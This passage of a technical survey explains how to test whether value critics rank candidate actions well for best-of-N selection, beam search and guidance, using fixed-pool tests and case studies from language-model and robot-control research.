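The rank calibration curve, the tail excess and the plot of high-scoring errors require candidates with known true values. For a finished answer, an exact checker can often supply the true value. For a half-written solution or a robot's next movement, an engineer has to measure it by letting the system continue from each candidate many times. The engineer can then compare the critic's ranking with the measured values in each pool.

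### The fixed-pool test

1. Choose a situation, such as a prompt, a partial solution or a robot state, and make sure the system can return to exactly that point. A language model only needs the same text again. A robot usually needs a simulator that can restore the state.
2. Sample a pool of candidates from the generator that the critic will work with, and freeze the pool before any critic scores it. Another generator's outputs are a poor substitute, since Gui and colleagues found reward models that ranked one language model's programs usefully and another's worse than chance.
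3. Let the system finish the task n times from each candidate, and take the average return as the candidate's true value. If the critic will also choose at later steps, it should do so in these continuations too, because the value depends on how the work continues.
4. Within each pool, calculate the rank correlation between scores and true values, the regret of the critic's choice, and the regret of a random pick.
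5. Repeat step 4 for several pool sizes, for example with the first 4, 16 and 64 candidates of the same pool.

Kendall's τ is a common rank correlation. It is the share of pairs that the critic puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means 70 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

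Kendall's τ counts every pair of candidates equally, but best-of-N uses only the top of the ranking, so a high τ is not enough to show that a critic chooses well. A pool of 64 candidates has 2,016 pairs. If a critic puts the worst candidate first and ranks the other 63 perfectly, it gets only 63 pairs wrong and τ is 0.94, but its choice has the highest possible regret.

The regret of a random pick is, on average, the best true value in the pool minus the mean true value. Dividing the critic's regret by this baseline gives the normalised regret, which is 0 for a perfect choice, 1 for a choice no better than random, and above 1 for a worse choice. Without the baseline, a low regret may only mean that all the candidates were about equally good.

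### What the true values cost

If a candidate succeeds with probability p, the success rate measured from n continuations has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 0.5 and n = 64, the standard error is 0.0625. The standard error of the difference between two such candidates is √2 times as large, or 0.088, so a measured difference must exceed about 0.17 to be significant at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

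| Continuations per candidate | Standard error | Smallest clear difference between two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| 768 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

Sampling 64 continuations for each of 16 candidates on 200 prompts takes 204,800 continuations in total. Resolving differences of 0.05 between candidates would take about 2.5 million. If the system allows it, using the same random numbers for rival candidates' continuations can reduce the noise in the estimated difference between them, because both are then exposed to the same chance events.

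The limit of 0.17 applies to a single pair. Errors on different prompts are independent, so they largely cancel in an average. Over 200 prompts, the noise from 64 continuations adds only about 0.004 to the standard error of the chosen candidates' average value. An engineer who only wants to know whether the critic beats a random pick is better off using the budget for more prompts than for more continuations.

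Maximisation bias also inflates measured regret, because regret is calculated from the highest measured value in the pool. If 16 candidates all succeed half the time, the highest success rate measured from 64 continuations each averages about 0.61. The critic appears to have a regret of 0.11, although no other choice would have been better. As in double Q-learning, using half of the continuations to identify the best candidate and the other half to estimate its value removes this inflation, but the resulting regret may be slightly too low. The critic's measured gain over a random pick has neither bias, because the critic's choice does not depend on the continuations.

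### How a critic can pass other tests and still rank badly

Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with 90 per cent of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10 per cent correct. A critic scores every answer to an easy prompt 0.9 and every answer to a hard prompt 0.1. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, because they match the share of correct answers in each group. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies 90 per cent of answers correctly. Its average squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a critic that scores every answer 0.5. But all candidates for a given prompt get the same score, so best-of-N with this critic picks at random.

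This critic has learned which prompts are hard, and the usual measures mostly test for that. Small extra errors in its scores would determine which candidate it picks from each pool. If those errors favoured incorrect answers, the critic would pick correct answers less often than random selection would, but the other measures would hardly change.

Developers who train critics on partial solutions often monitor the explained variance,

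$$1-\frac{\sum (v-\hat v)^2}{\sum (v-\bar v)^2}$$

where v is the true value, v̂ is the critic's estimate and v̄ is the average true value. If true values differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 and within a pool with one of 0.05, a critic that knows only each prompt's average reaches an explained variance of 0.97.

A training procedure can improve these figures even if nobody has tested the ranking. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied critics in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models. Developers often start such a critic from a reward model, which was trained to score only finished answers and gives lower scores to less complete text. If a pool contained partial solutions of different lengths, this fault would favour the longer ones regardless of quality. Yuan and colleagues first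 train the critic on full returns from a fixed generator, until its loss and explained variance show that it has converged. They also use full returns when they train the critic later. Under a common alternative setting, the final reward shrinks by 5 per cent per token, so less than 1 per cent of it would directly reach a token 100 places earlier. Together the two changes raised the language model's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. This gain is strong evidence that the old critic was damaging training, but it does not measure how well the new critic ranks rival steps.

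### Contrastive critics that recognise goals but misrank actions

Singh's comparison from July 2026 applies the fixed-pool test to contrastive critics, which score how well an action fits a goal. One network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s,a), another turns the goal g into a vector ψ(g), and the score is their dot product. Training raises the score for goals that the recorded system reached later and lowers it for goals from other recordings. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the score would be

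$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)} + c$$

where p(g | s,a) is the probability of the goal among future states, with later ones discounted, p(g) is its overall frequency, and c is a constant. For one state and one goal, p(g) and c are the same for every action, so this score ranks actions by how well they lead to the goal under the recorded behaviour.

A real network may not learn f*, because training compares goals for one action, whereas best-of-N compares actions for one goal. For example, a direct route and a detour may both make the intended goal easy to tell apart from an unrelated one. A common variant divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors to get their cosine. This variant also loses the theoretical guarantee, because a score limited to between −1 and 1 cannot generally represent f*.

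The usual test of a contrastive critic is the retrieval AUC, the probability that it scores a goal the system reached above an unrelated one. On eight simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the contrastive critics had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00. However, they selected poor actions in Singh's two-dimensional problem, where the exact values are known. With pools of 256 actions, the dot-product critic had an average regret of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for a random pick and 0.08 for the bootstrapped critic. The cosine critic's regret was 0.64, but this varied so much between training runs that it is not clearly worse than random. As the pools grew, both contrastive critics selected actions with higher scores and lower true values.

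For the simulated robots, Singh froze 1,500 situations per task, with goals 1 to 60 steps away, and drew five pools of 64 actions for each. Singh took the true values from three separately trained value networks instead of from continuations. This takes less computation, but the networks may be wrong, so before looking at any critic's scores, Singh set conditions for trusting the networks. The spread of values within a pool had to be more than twice the typical disagreement between the networks. A task qualified only if this held in at least half of its situations, or in at least half of those in one distance range, and if the networks' rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.70.

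Only PointMaze, in which a point moves through a maze, qualified, with 56 per cent of the distant goals meeting the condition and an average correlation of 0.88. The best figures for AntMaze, which uses a four-legged robot, were 27 per cent and 0.55, and for HumanoidMaze they were 5 per cent and 0.42. Singh had already excluded AntSoccer because the available value network succeeded in only about 5 per cent of attempts and there was no suitable generator. The table shows the PointMaze results.

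| Critic | Retrieval AUC | Rank correlation in the pool | Normalised regret | Gain in executed return over a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Contrastive, dot product | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.007 |
| Contrastive, cosine | 0.96 | 0.23 | 1.15 | about 0 |
| Cosine with an added bootstrapping loss | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.005 |

The bootstrapped critic had the worst retrieval score but ranked actions best. Its correlation of 0.90 probably overstates its accuracy, because the reference networks belong to the same family of methods. It was also trained with an expectile level of 0.9, and a reference trained in a similar way may not reveal errors that come from such an optimistic target. The exact-value problem does not depend on such a reference, and the bootstrapped critic ranked actions best there too. The gap on PointMaze also persisted when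 Singh included situations where the reference was unreliable, with correlations of 0.83, 0.34 and 0.17 for the first three critics.

For the last column, Singh restored 102 PointMaze states in the simulator, executed the action each critic chose and let the same policy finish the task five times. The gains are small because reaching the goal one step sooner adds at most 0.01 to the return. The bootstrapped critic clearly beat the two cosine critics, but its advantage over the dot-product critic was within the margin of error. Only one action differed between these runs, and the policy that took over could make up for a poor one.

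No critic clearly beat a random pick in AntMaze or HumanoidMaze. The AntMaze measurements were too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in PointMaze. The HumanoidMaze measurements, from 408 states, were precise enough to rule it out, and all differences from a random pick were between −0.002 and 0.001.

Singh then separated the effect of the training method from that of the network design. The bootstrapped critic processes the state, action and goal in one joint network, which is more flexible than a dot product. Singh trained both designs with both methods and got these rank correlations on PointMaze.

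| Training | Dot product | Joint network |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Bootstrapped | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Changing the critic's training helped much more than changing its design. This is probably because bootstrapping gives the critic graded targets that reflect how far away a goal is, while contrastive training only trains it to distinguish goals that belong to an action from those that don't. Limiting the scores with a cosine didn't help consistently. It reduced regret in the two-dimensional problem, where many candidates lay outside the critic's support, but increased it on PointMaze, where the candidates lay inside the support.

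A critic can retrieve well and still give graded values. A critic with a separate network for each of its two outputs kept retrieval AUCs above 0.96 and predicted progress towards the goal about as well as the bootstrapped critic. When the outputs shared a network, the correlation with progress on HumanoidMaze fell from 0.79 to 0.16. These correlations compare scores across different situations, so they do not show how well the two-output critic ranks a pool of candidates.

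### Ranking tests on language-model critics

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) ran an early fixed-pool test of a language-model critic in *VinePPO*, which first appeared in 2024. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics with PPO and sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution. They averaged 256 continuations of each step to get its true value. For most of the training run, the critic picked the best of the five at close to the chance rate of 20 per cent, and it improved only slightly. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which developers take as a sign that a critic is working well.

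Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the average result of nine fresh continuations from each step. These averages identified the best of the five candidate steps much more often, so the candidates differed enough to be told apart. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while those of the sampled averages shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorised typical openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps. Their test counts a slightly worse step and a disastrous one as the same error, so it does not measure how much worse the bad picks were than the best step.

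Critics for agents that act over many steps can also rank early actions poorly. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) sampled rival actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They sorted the situations into thirds by the number of steps remaining. The PPO critic ordered pairs of actions less accurately when more steps remained. Its accuracy approached 50 per cent in the third farthest from the end, although it could still predict returns to some extent there. Noise in the measured values may explain part of the drop if early actions differ less in true value. Accuracy also rose and fell during training. An engineer should therefore test the exact version of the critic that will be used and report results for early and late decisions separately.

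A critic with low pairwise accuracy can still be useful for selection. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested a PPO critic on ALFWorld in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. The critic correctly ordered only 57 per cent of 195 pairs of rival actions with different measured success rates. But the agent completed 70.4 per cent of games when the critic chose among four candidate actions at every step, compared with 56.9 per cent when the agent took a majority vote among the same four. A rule that only spotted actions that finished the task at once reached 59.5 per cent, so spotting such actions accounted for only a small part of the gain.

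The measured accuracy is low partly because the reference is noisy. Gao and colleagues used three continuations per candidate. If two actions have true success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, three continuations of each will rank them wrongly in a quarter of the cases where the measured rates differ. A perfect critic would then appear only 75 per cent accurate, and a measured accuracy of 57 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64 per cent.

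The critic also ranked pairs more accurately when its scores were further apart, ordering 53 per cent correctly in the lower half of score gaps and 71 per cent in the top quarter. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly. If most wrong choices are between nearly equal actions, they do little harm, and a few good choices at decisive moments can add up over a game of up to 40 steps. In Singh's PointMaze experiment, by contrast, the critic changed only a single action, and its excellent ranking brought hardly any gain. Testing a critic therefore requires both a fixed-pool test and a trial of the complete system, in which the critic selects as often as it will in practice.

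### Tracking how value changes along a solution

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether a critic detects when a step makes a solution more or less likely to succeed. In one example, a language model correctly derives sin² x = 0 and then wrongly claims that x = 0 is the only solution. Continuations showed that this claim lowered the probability of success by 0.99, but the PPO critic raised its estimate by 0.04.

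Wang and colleagues took 512 responses from each of five stages of training. They estimated the true value at nine points in every response, using up to 128 continuations per point. They then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the true value between neighbouring points. The PPO critic was right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first stage and 45.9 per cent at the last, so training made it slightly worse than guessing. Many of the true changes were too small to measure reliably, which pulls all such figures towards 50 per cent.

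This test follows one response instead of comparing rival continuations, so it is not a fixed-pool test. Suppose one next step raises the probability of success by 0.30 and another raises it by 0.05, but a critic predicts rises of 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. The critic correctly predicts that both steps help, but it ranks the worse one higher. Still, a critic that cannot tell improvement from decline is unlikely to rank steps well.

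Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the way a standard critic works. It estimates the value at each position separately, and every position in a response has the same training label, the final outcome. Their alternative starts from Bayes' rule. If V is the probability of success, adding a token a to the text s changes its log-odds by

$$\log\frac{V(s,a)}{1-V(s,a)} - \log\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)} = \log\frac{\Pr(a\mid s,\text{ success})}{\Pr(a\mid s,\text{ failure})}$$

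A token that is twice as common in successful continuations as in failed ones doubles the odds of success, which raises the probability of success, V, from 0.50 to 0.67, or from 0.10 to 0.18. The tracking critic, TPPO, therefore outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from the same final outcomes as a standard critic and needs no extra continuations or labels for individual steps. Training doesn't guarantee that the numbers match the true ratios, so experiments have to show whether TPPO improves on a standard critic.

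When the generator was held fixed and both critics used the same loss, the tracking critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7 per cent of the time and the standard critic 50.7 per cent. For changes larger than their standard error, the figures were 53.9 and 51.1 per cent. These improvements are small, and accuracy remained very low. The difference was larger, at 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points over the last four stages, when each critic trained together with its own generator, partly because the standard critic got worse.

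The generators improved more than one would expect from these accuracies. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6 to 41.6 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. In this type of training, PPO calculates each token's score as the final outcome minus the critic's estimate at that point, so a more accurate estimate helps even if the critic still cannot rank rival steps. With the tracking critic, the sign of that difference matched the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often, a much larger gain than in predicting the direction of change.

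## Choosing robot actions with a critic

Robot control is especially demanding for a critic that ranks outputs, because the system makes many choices within a single task. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers mostly train these models to imitate recorded demonstrations, including clumsy ones. The models generate movements from random noise, so they can propose several for the same situation. A critic can then choose among these movements without any change to the model.

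The system repeats four steps until the task is done or time runs out:

1. The model proposes N chunks, which are short sequences of movements.
2. The critic gives each chunk a score, Q(s,a).
3. The robot carries out the highest-scoring chunk, or the first part of it.
4. The cameras record the new situation, and the system returns to step 1.

The number of choices in a task depends on how much of each chunk the robot carries out before choosing the next. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three models in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*. With SmolVLA and MolmoAct2, the robot chose a new chunk every 10 time steps, and with π0.5 every 50. A 200-step task would therefore take 20 choices with SmolVLA or MolmoAct2 and 4 with π0.5.

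### How repeated choices multiply

A single best-of-N choice can make a candidate at most N times as likely as it was before, because the density of the winner's rank, N·u^(N−1), never exceeds N. Over H choices these factors multiply, so a whole sequence of actions can become up to N^H times as likely:

$$\frac{p_{\text{selected}}(a_1,\dots,a_H)}{p_{\text{policy}}(a_1,\dots,a_H)} \le N^H$$

With 4 candidates and 20 choices, the limit is about a trillion.

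How much this limit matters depends on how the robot fails. Suppose the policy fails in 2.8 per cent of episodes without a critic, and each failure is caused by a single action chunk whose risk doesn't depend on earlier choices. Then the worst possible critic, choosing among four candidates each time, could raise the failure rate to at most 1 − 0.972⁴, or about 11 per cent, however many choices the episode contains.

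A critic can make failures that build up over several choices far more common. Suppose a fifth of the policy's chunks drift to the left, and the robot fails only if three in a row do. Without a critic, any three consecutive chunks all drift left with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. A critic that always prefers leftward chunks raises the probability per choice from 20 to 59 per cent when it chooses from N = 4 chunks. The probability of three in a row rises to 21 per cent, 26 times as high as before. The policy produces leftward chunks fairly often even without the critic, but with it the robot executes fewer of the other chunks that would interrupt the drift.

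### The collapse on MolmoAct2

Kim and colleagues tested MolmoAct2, a model with 5.5 billion parameters, on LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark with four groups of simulated manipulation tasks, each run in its original form and with four kinds of alteration. MolmoAct2 completed 75.0 per cent of 2,000 episodes on its own and 4.3 per cent when a critic chose among four candidate action chunks. The success rate fell from 83.0 to 1.0 per cent in the Object group and from 65.8 to 0.2 per cent in the LIBERO-10 group.

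Larger pools made the results worse. In the table for the Goal group, the critic's advantage is the chosen chunk's score minus the average score of its pool.

| Candidates | Success rate | Critic's average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 75.4% | 0 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 0.224 |
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.344 |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.446 |

Kim and colleagues say this combination of rising advantage and falling success is characteristic of overoptimisation. The rise alone is weak evidence of overoptimisation, because the highest of 16 scores tends to be further above the average than the highest of 4, even with a perfect critic.

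The size of the advantage is more revealing. A standard identity in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, relates the advantages to the total gain from selection. Without discounting, it is

$$\text{gain in expected return} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H}\big(Q(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)\big)\right]$$

Here Q and V are the true values under the unaided policy, and the average is over episodes with selection. If a success is worth 1, the gain in the Goal group cannot exceed 0.246, because the policy already succeeds 75.4 per cent of the time. Two choices with a true advantage of 0.224 each would together exceed that limit. Discounting changes the figures, but over an episode with many choices the critic's advantages still add up to an impossible gain. An engineer can make this check without measuring the true value of any candidate.

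The critic's training target was not optimistic. Kim and colleagues used squared error and bootstrapped from the action the policy actually took next, so the critic estimates the unaided policy's average return. They also trained ten networks for each task and lowered every score according to how much the networks disagreed:

$$\bar Q = \text{mean}(Q_1,\dots,Q_{10}) - 0.5\cdot\text{standard deviation}(Q_1,\dots,Q_{10})$$

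So neither an expectile loss nor the lack of a penalty explains the collapse. But the penalty may have been too weak, and it can't detect an error that all ten networks share.

Kim and colleagues also checked their critics before using them. On LIBERO, the critics' scores were higher in successful episodes than in failed ones, and they rose as successful episodes progressed. But this test compares scores across different situations, so, like the retrieval test that contrastive critics passed, it does not show whether a critic can rank several action chunks proposed for the same situation.

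### What could explain the collapse

According to Kim and colleagues, the critic is reliable only near the actions in its limited training data. Picking the highest-scoring candidate (best-of-N) tends to select unusual actions whose scores are too high, and these fail when the robot carries them out. They checked that best-of-N used the same saved critic and penalty as their other methods, that higher scores counted as better, and that the candidates were independent samples.

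In the unaltered scenes, failures rose from 2.8 to 91.8 per cent, 33 times the original rate. If each failure came from a single bad chunk, independent of the others, choosing among four candidates could have raised the rate only to about 11 per cent. At least three choices per episode must have contributed, because two choices among four candidates can multiply the failure rate by no more than 16. If the software worked as intended, the critic must have repeatedly favoured chunks that were harmless individually but caused failure in combination, or led the robot into situations where the policy's own proposals were poor.

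Switching between plans could also have caused the collapse. A robot can pass an obstacle on either side, but it may collide if it keeps switching sides. Without the critic, the policy also starts every chunk from fresh noise and could switch just as freely, yet it succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time in the unaltered scenes. Switching would explain the collapse only if the critic's rankings made it much more frequent.

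A software fault is harder to exclude. A natural control is to generate four candidates and pick one at random, but Kim and colleagues don't list this among their checks. A random pick has the same distribution as an ordinary sample, so success should stay near 75 per cent. If success fell, the fault would lie in how the system generates or executes the candidates; otherwise, the critic's choices would be responsible.

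All results come from a single training seed. One unlucky training run is unlikely to explain the collapse, because each task had its own set of critics and success fell in all four groups. But a mistake in the code or settings that the tasks share could still have caused it.

### The same selection on SmolVLA and π0.5

Kim and colleagues applied the same selection method to SmolVLA on 40 LIBERO tasks and to π0.5 on 18 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The table gives success rates in per cent and also includes QGF and AGF, two methods that use the critic's gradient instead of choosing among finished chunks.

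| Model and benchmark | Unaided | Best-of-N | QGF | AGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 67.9 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 44.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| MolmoAct2, LIBERO-Pro | 75.0 | 4.3 | 76.1 | 76.2 |

Best-of-N did no visible harm to SmolVLA or π0.5, but it helped very little. SmolVLA improved by 0.5 percentage points across 2,000 episodes and π0.5 by 1.6 points across 900, and chance could produce gains of that size. Kim and colleagues tried pools of 4, 8 and 16 and reported the best size for each group of tasks, which also biases the gains somewhat upward.

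### Small corrections with the critic's gradient

All three models generate a chunk by flow matching, which follows a learned velocity v from noise to a finished movement. QGF, short for Q-Guided Flow, applies gradient guidance to this process. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to avoid scoring half-finished actions, which the critic has never encountered in training. If t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished action), QGF first estimates the finished action in one large step and then takes the critic's gradient there:

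$$\hat a = a_t + (1-t)\,v(s,a_t,t), \qquad a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\,\big[v(s,a_t,t) + w\,\nabla_{\hat a}Q(s,\hat a)\big]$$

The weight w sets the strength of the push, and δ is the step size.

Adjoint Guidance Flow (AGF), the method that Kim and colleagues propose, accounts for how the remaining steps will change the action. It looks for the pushes u_t that maximise

$$Q(s,a) - \int_0^1 \frac{\|u_t\|^2}{2\beta}\,dt$$

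where a is the finished chunk and β controls how cheap it is to depart from the policy. The best push at each moment is β times the sensitivity of the final score to the half-finished action. Kim and colleagues calculate this sensitivity by working backwards from the finished chunk, then train a small network to predict it. The robot no longer needs the critic during operation, and each guidance step runs 3.6 times faster than with QGF.

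Kim and colleagues suggest that guidance helps where best-of-N fails because it makes local corrections to the policy's actions, which keeps them within the range of the critic's data. Best-of-N limits how much more likely a chunk becomes, but it can still select one that is far from the policy's typical movements. Guidance's small corrections limit that distance. This explanation is plausible, but they do not measure how far guidance moved the finished chunks.

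The simulated gains on MolmoAct2 are also weak evidence that its critic was sound. AGF added 1.2 points, but Kim and colleagues chose the guidance strength on the same tasks they used to measure that gain. When they chose it on all but one task in a group and tested it on the remaining task, the average gain was 2.8 points for SmolVLA but only about 0.3 for MolmoAct2. Fine-tuning MolmoAct2 on the critic's gradients lowered its success rate to about 56 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to unstable training at that model size, though a poor critic could also have contributed.

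Guidance did much better on a real robot arm. Kim and colleagues trained new critics and a new version of MolmoAct2 for the arm, but kept the guidance strength from the SmolVLA simulations without adjusting it on the robot. Over 75 paired episodes, AGF raised success from 66.7 to 84.0 per cent, while QGF reached 68.0 per cent. Most of AGF's improvement came from a long task: opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it. Kim and colleagues did not test best-of-N on the robot, so the experiment does not show whether selection would have failed there too.

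Following a critic's gradient can also lead a policy to choose worse actions. Zhou and colleagues compared QGF with an older method that takes the gradient directly at the half-finished action. The older method's actions scored higher than those from best-of-N but were further from the training data. Over 20 simulated tasks, the older method succeeded 44 per cent of the time and QGF 53 per cent. QGF also did worse when the weight w was too large.

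### Where selection has improved control

Zhou and colleagues also provide one of the clearest cases of selection working in large pools. They trained critics on datasets of 100 million recorded steps, with chunks of five actions, and compared the methods over ten training seeds. Best-of-4 did worse than QGF, but best-of-16 matched it or did slightly better. More candidates helped even though these critics used implicit Q-learning with an optimistic expectile level of 0.9. Each score was the lower of two networks' estimates. The drawback of best-of-N was the extra computation, because the policy has to generate every candidate in full.

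*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) introduced Q-chunking, which uses best-of-N to choose both the robot's actions and the next chunk in the critic's training targets. The targets therefore reflect how the system will act. If the robot keeps learning by trial, the returns it observes can also correct the critic when it overrates a chunk, but a critic trained only on recordings gets no such correction.

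In *VGAS* (2026), an imitation policy trained on only a few demonstrations per task completed 39.8 per cent of LIBERO episodes. Best-of-N with a Q-chunking critic lowered this to 37.9 per cent, which *VGAS* attributes to overrated near misses and the drift that follows them. A training penalty on the scores of unfamiliar actions raised the result to 42.2 per cent. *VGAS* suggests that such a penalty also pushes the scores of good candidates together, which makes them harder to rank. A training term designed to preserve the differences between those scores, combined with a larger network, raised success to 49.0 per cent.

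Critics trained on larger and more varied recordings have been used to choose actions on real robots. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained one critic on about 175,000 recorded episodes from two kinds of robot, again with a penalty on unfamiliar actions. Their method, V-GPS, gave the last three steps of each demonstration a higher reward than the rest, so the critic learned which actions lead to completion. At every step, V-GPS scored several proposed actions and favoured the higher-scoring ones, with adjustable randomness. Nakamoto and colleagues report an 82 per cent improvement on real manipulation tasks and gains for all five policies they tested, including OpenVLA.

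In a later test by another group, however, OpenVLA did worse with V-GPS than on its own in four simulated tasks (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025, *RoboMonkey*). The group was comparing V-GPS with its own method, which raised OpenVLA's average success by 9 points to 47.5 per cent. On real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the group's method added 25 points, although each system had only 40 trials.

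Kwok and colleagues trained RoboMonkey's scorer on 20 million comparisons between actions sampled for recorded situations. It was trained to give the higher score to whichever action was closer to the human expert's, so it is not a value critic. Unusual actions therefore tend to score badly, which offers some protection against choosing them, but a good action also scores badly if the expert did something else. RoboMonkey opens or closes the gripper by majority vote among the policy's proposals, so the scorer can't make the robot drop an object when most proposals would keep the gripper closed.

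Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, built protection against unusual actions into the selection rule itself. They add a separate model μ of how common each action is in the data, and choose the candidate with the highest

$$\text{mean}(Q_i) - \lambda\cdot\text{standard deviation}(Q_i) + w\cdot z\big(\log\mu(a\mid s)\big)$$

The function z measures how typical an action is compared with the other candidates in its pool, in standard deviations. An action two standard deviations less typical than average loses 2w. Because the scale is relative to the pool, w has a similar effect in every situation.

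On a standard collection of simulated tasks, GEM scored 89.7 for locomotion, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning, which trains its critic in a similar way. On simple mazes, GEM scored 88.9 and implicit Q-learning scored 46.2. GEM also uses a different policy, so selection alone does not explain these gains. But GEM's average scores on both sets of tasks kept rising as the number of candidates increased to about 1,024. When Wang and colleagues removed the typicality term at that pool size, the system chose poorly supported actions more often. GEM was less reliable in large mazes for a four-legged robot, where it scored 37.3 on one task and implicit Q-learning scored 42.0.

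### What separates the successes from the failures

Neither the number of candidates nor the number of choices explains why selection collapsed on MolmoAct2 but not in GEM or on SmolVLA. GEM worked with 1,024 candidates, while selection on MolmoAct2 failed with 4. A locomotion episode can last 1,000 steps with a new choice at each one, so GEM's N^H limit is far higher than MolmoAct2's. SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 both chose every ten steps on closely related tasks, yet only MolmoAct2 collapsed. A high limit makes a collapse possible, but a collapse also requires a critic that keeps scoring harmful actions highest.

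An optimistic training target does not explain the difference either. The critics that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict values above the mean chose actions well, while MolmoAct2's critics, trained to predict the mean, chose very poorly.

Data coverage fits the results better. Zhou and colleagues tested this directly by training critics on all, half or a quarter of their data. QGF did worse on some tasks with critics trained on less data, but it did about as well when they reduced the policy's data instead. Episodes from a single policy are particularly poor data for learning to rank actions, because they show the result of only one action in each situation. A very successful policy also provides few failures to learn from. In 30 episodes of an unaltered task, MolmoAct2 would fail less than once on average.

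Coverage does not explain why selection harmed MolmoAct2 but not SmolVLA, because SmolVLA's critics also learned from a single policy's episodes. In the Object group, SmolVLA already succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time without help, and selection did no harm. A test could narrow down the cause by trying each chunk from a fixed pool of MolmoAct2's candidates and letting the unaided policy finish the episode. If the chunks the critic ranked highest did worse than the others, its ranking would be at fault even when used only once. If they did about as well, the damage would have to come from repeated selection or a software fault.

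## Choosing language-model answers and reasoning steps with a critic

A critic can score a language model's finished answers or its partial solutions. Reranking applies best-of-N to finished answers. Beam search uses the critic after every step to decide which partial solutions to continue.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) gave an early sign that reranking too many solutions can lower accuracy. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, a model that scores finished solutions, accuracy improved as the pool grew to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. The paper attributes the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a very large pool is likely to contain. This result is now mostly of historical interest. Gui and colleagues, for example, found no clear decline with up to 256 mathematics answers when newer reward models were given the question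 as well as the answer.

### How beam search can lose the right path

A common form of beam search with width k repeats three steps:

1. The generator writes k different continuations of each of the k partial solutions in the beam, which gives k² candidates.
2. The critic scores all of them.
3. The search keeps the k candidates with the highest scores and deletes the others.

Reranking uses the critic once, to choose among complete answers, whereas beam search uses it at every step to discard candidates, which can't be recovered later. If the only promising path has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each selection, it has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 selections (0.95²⁰). A wrong step with a high score does further damage because the generator then continues from it, and every continuation includes the mistake.

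Beam search can still beat reranking, because a good critic makes the generator continue from sound partial solutions more often. A wrong step also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because the generator sometimes corrects it later.

### Process rewards and perplexity on MR-BEN

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers in the same beam search. They tested three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, which cover ten subjects in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One scorer was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on the success of sampled continuations. The other was the generator's own perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the generator. Searching by perplexity favours predictable text and requires no extra training.

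The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects and three runs. At width 1, the generator writes only one continuation per step, so there is nothing to select between.

| Scorer and generator | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward, Qwen | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Process reward, Llama | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
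| Process reward, Mistral | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Perplexity, Qwen | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity, Llama | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity, Mistral | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

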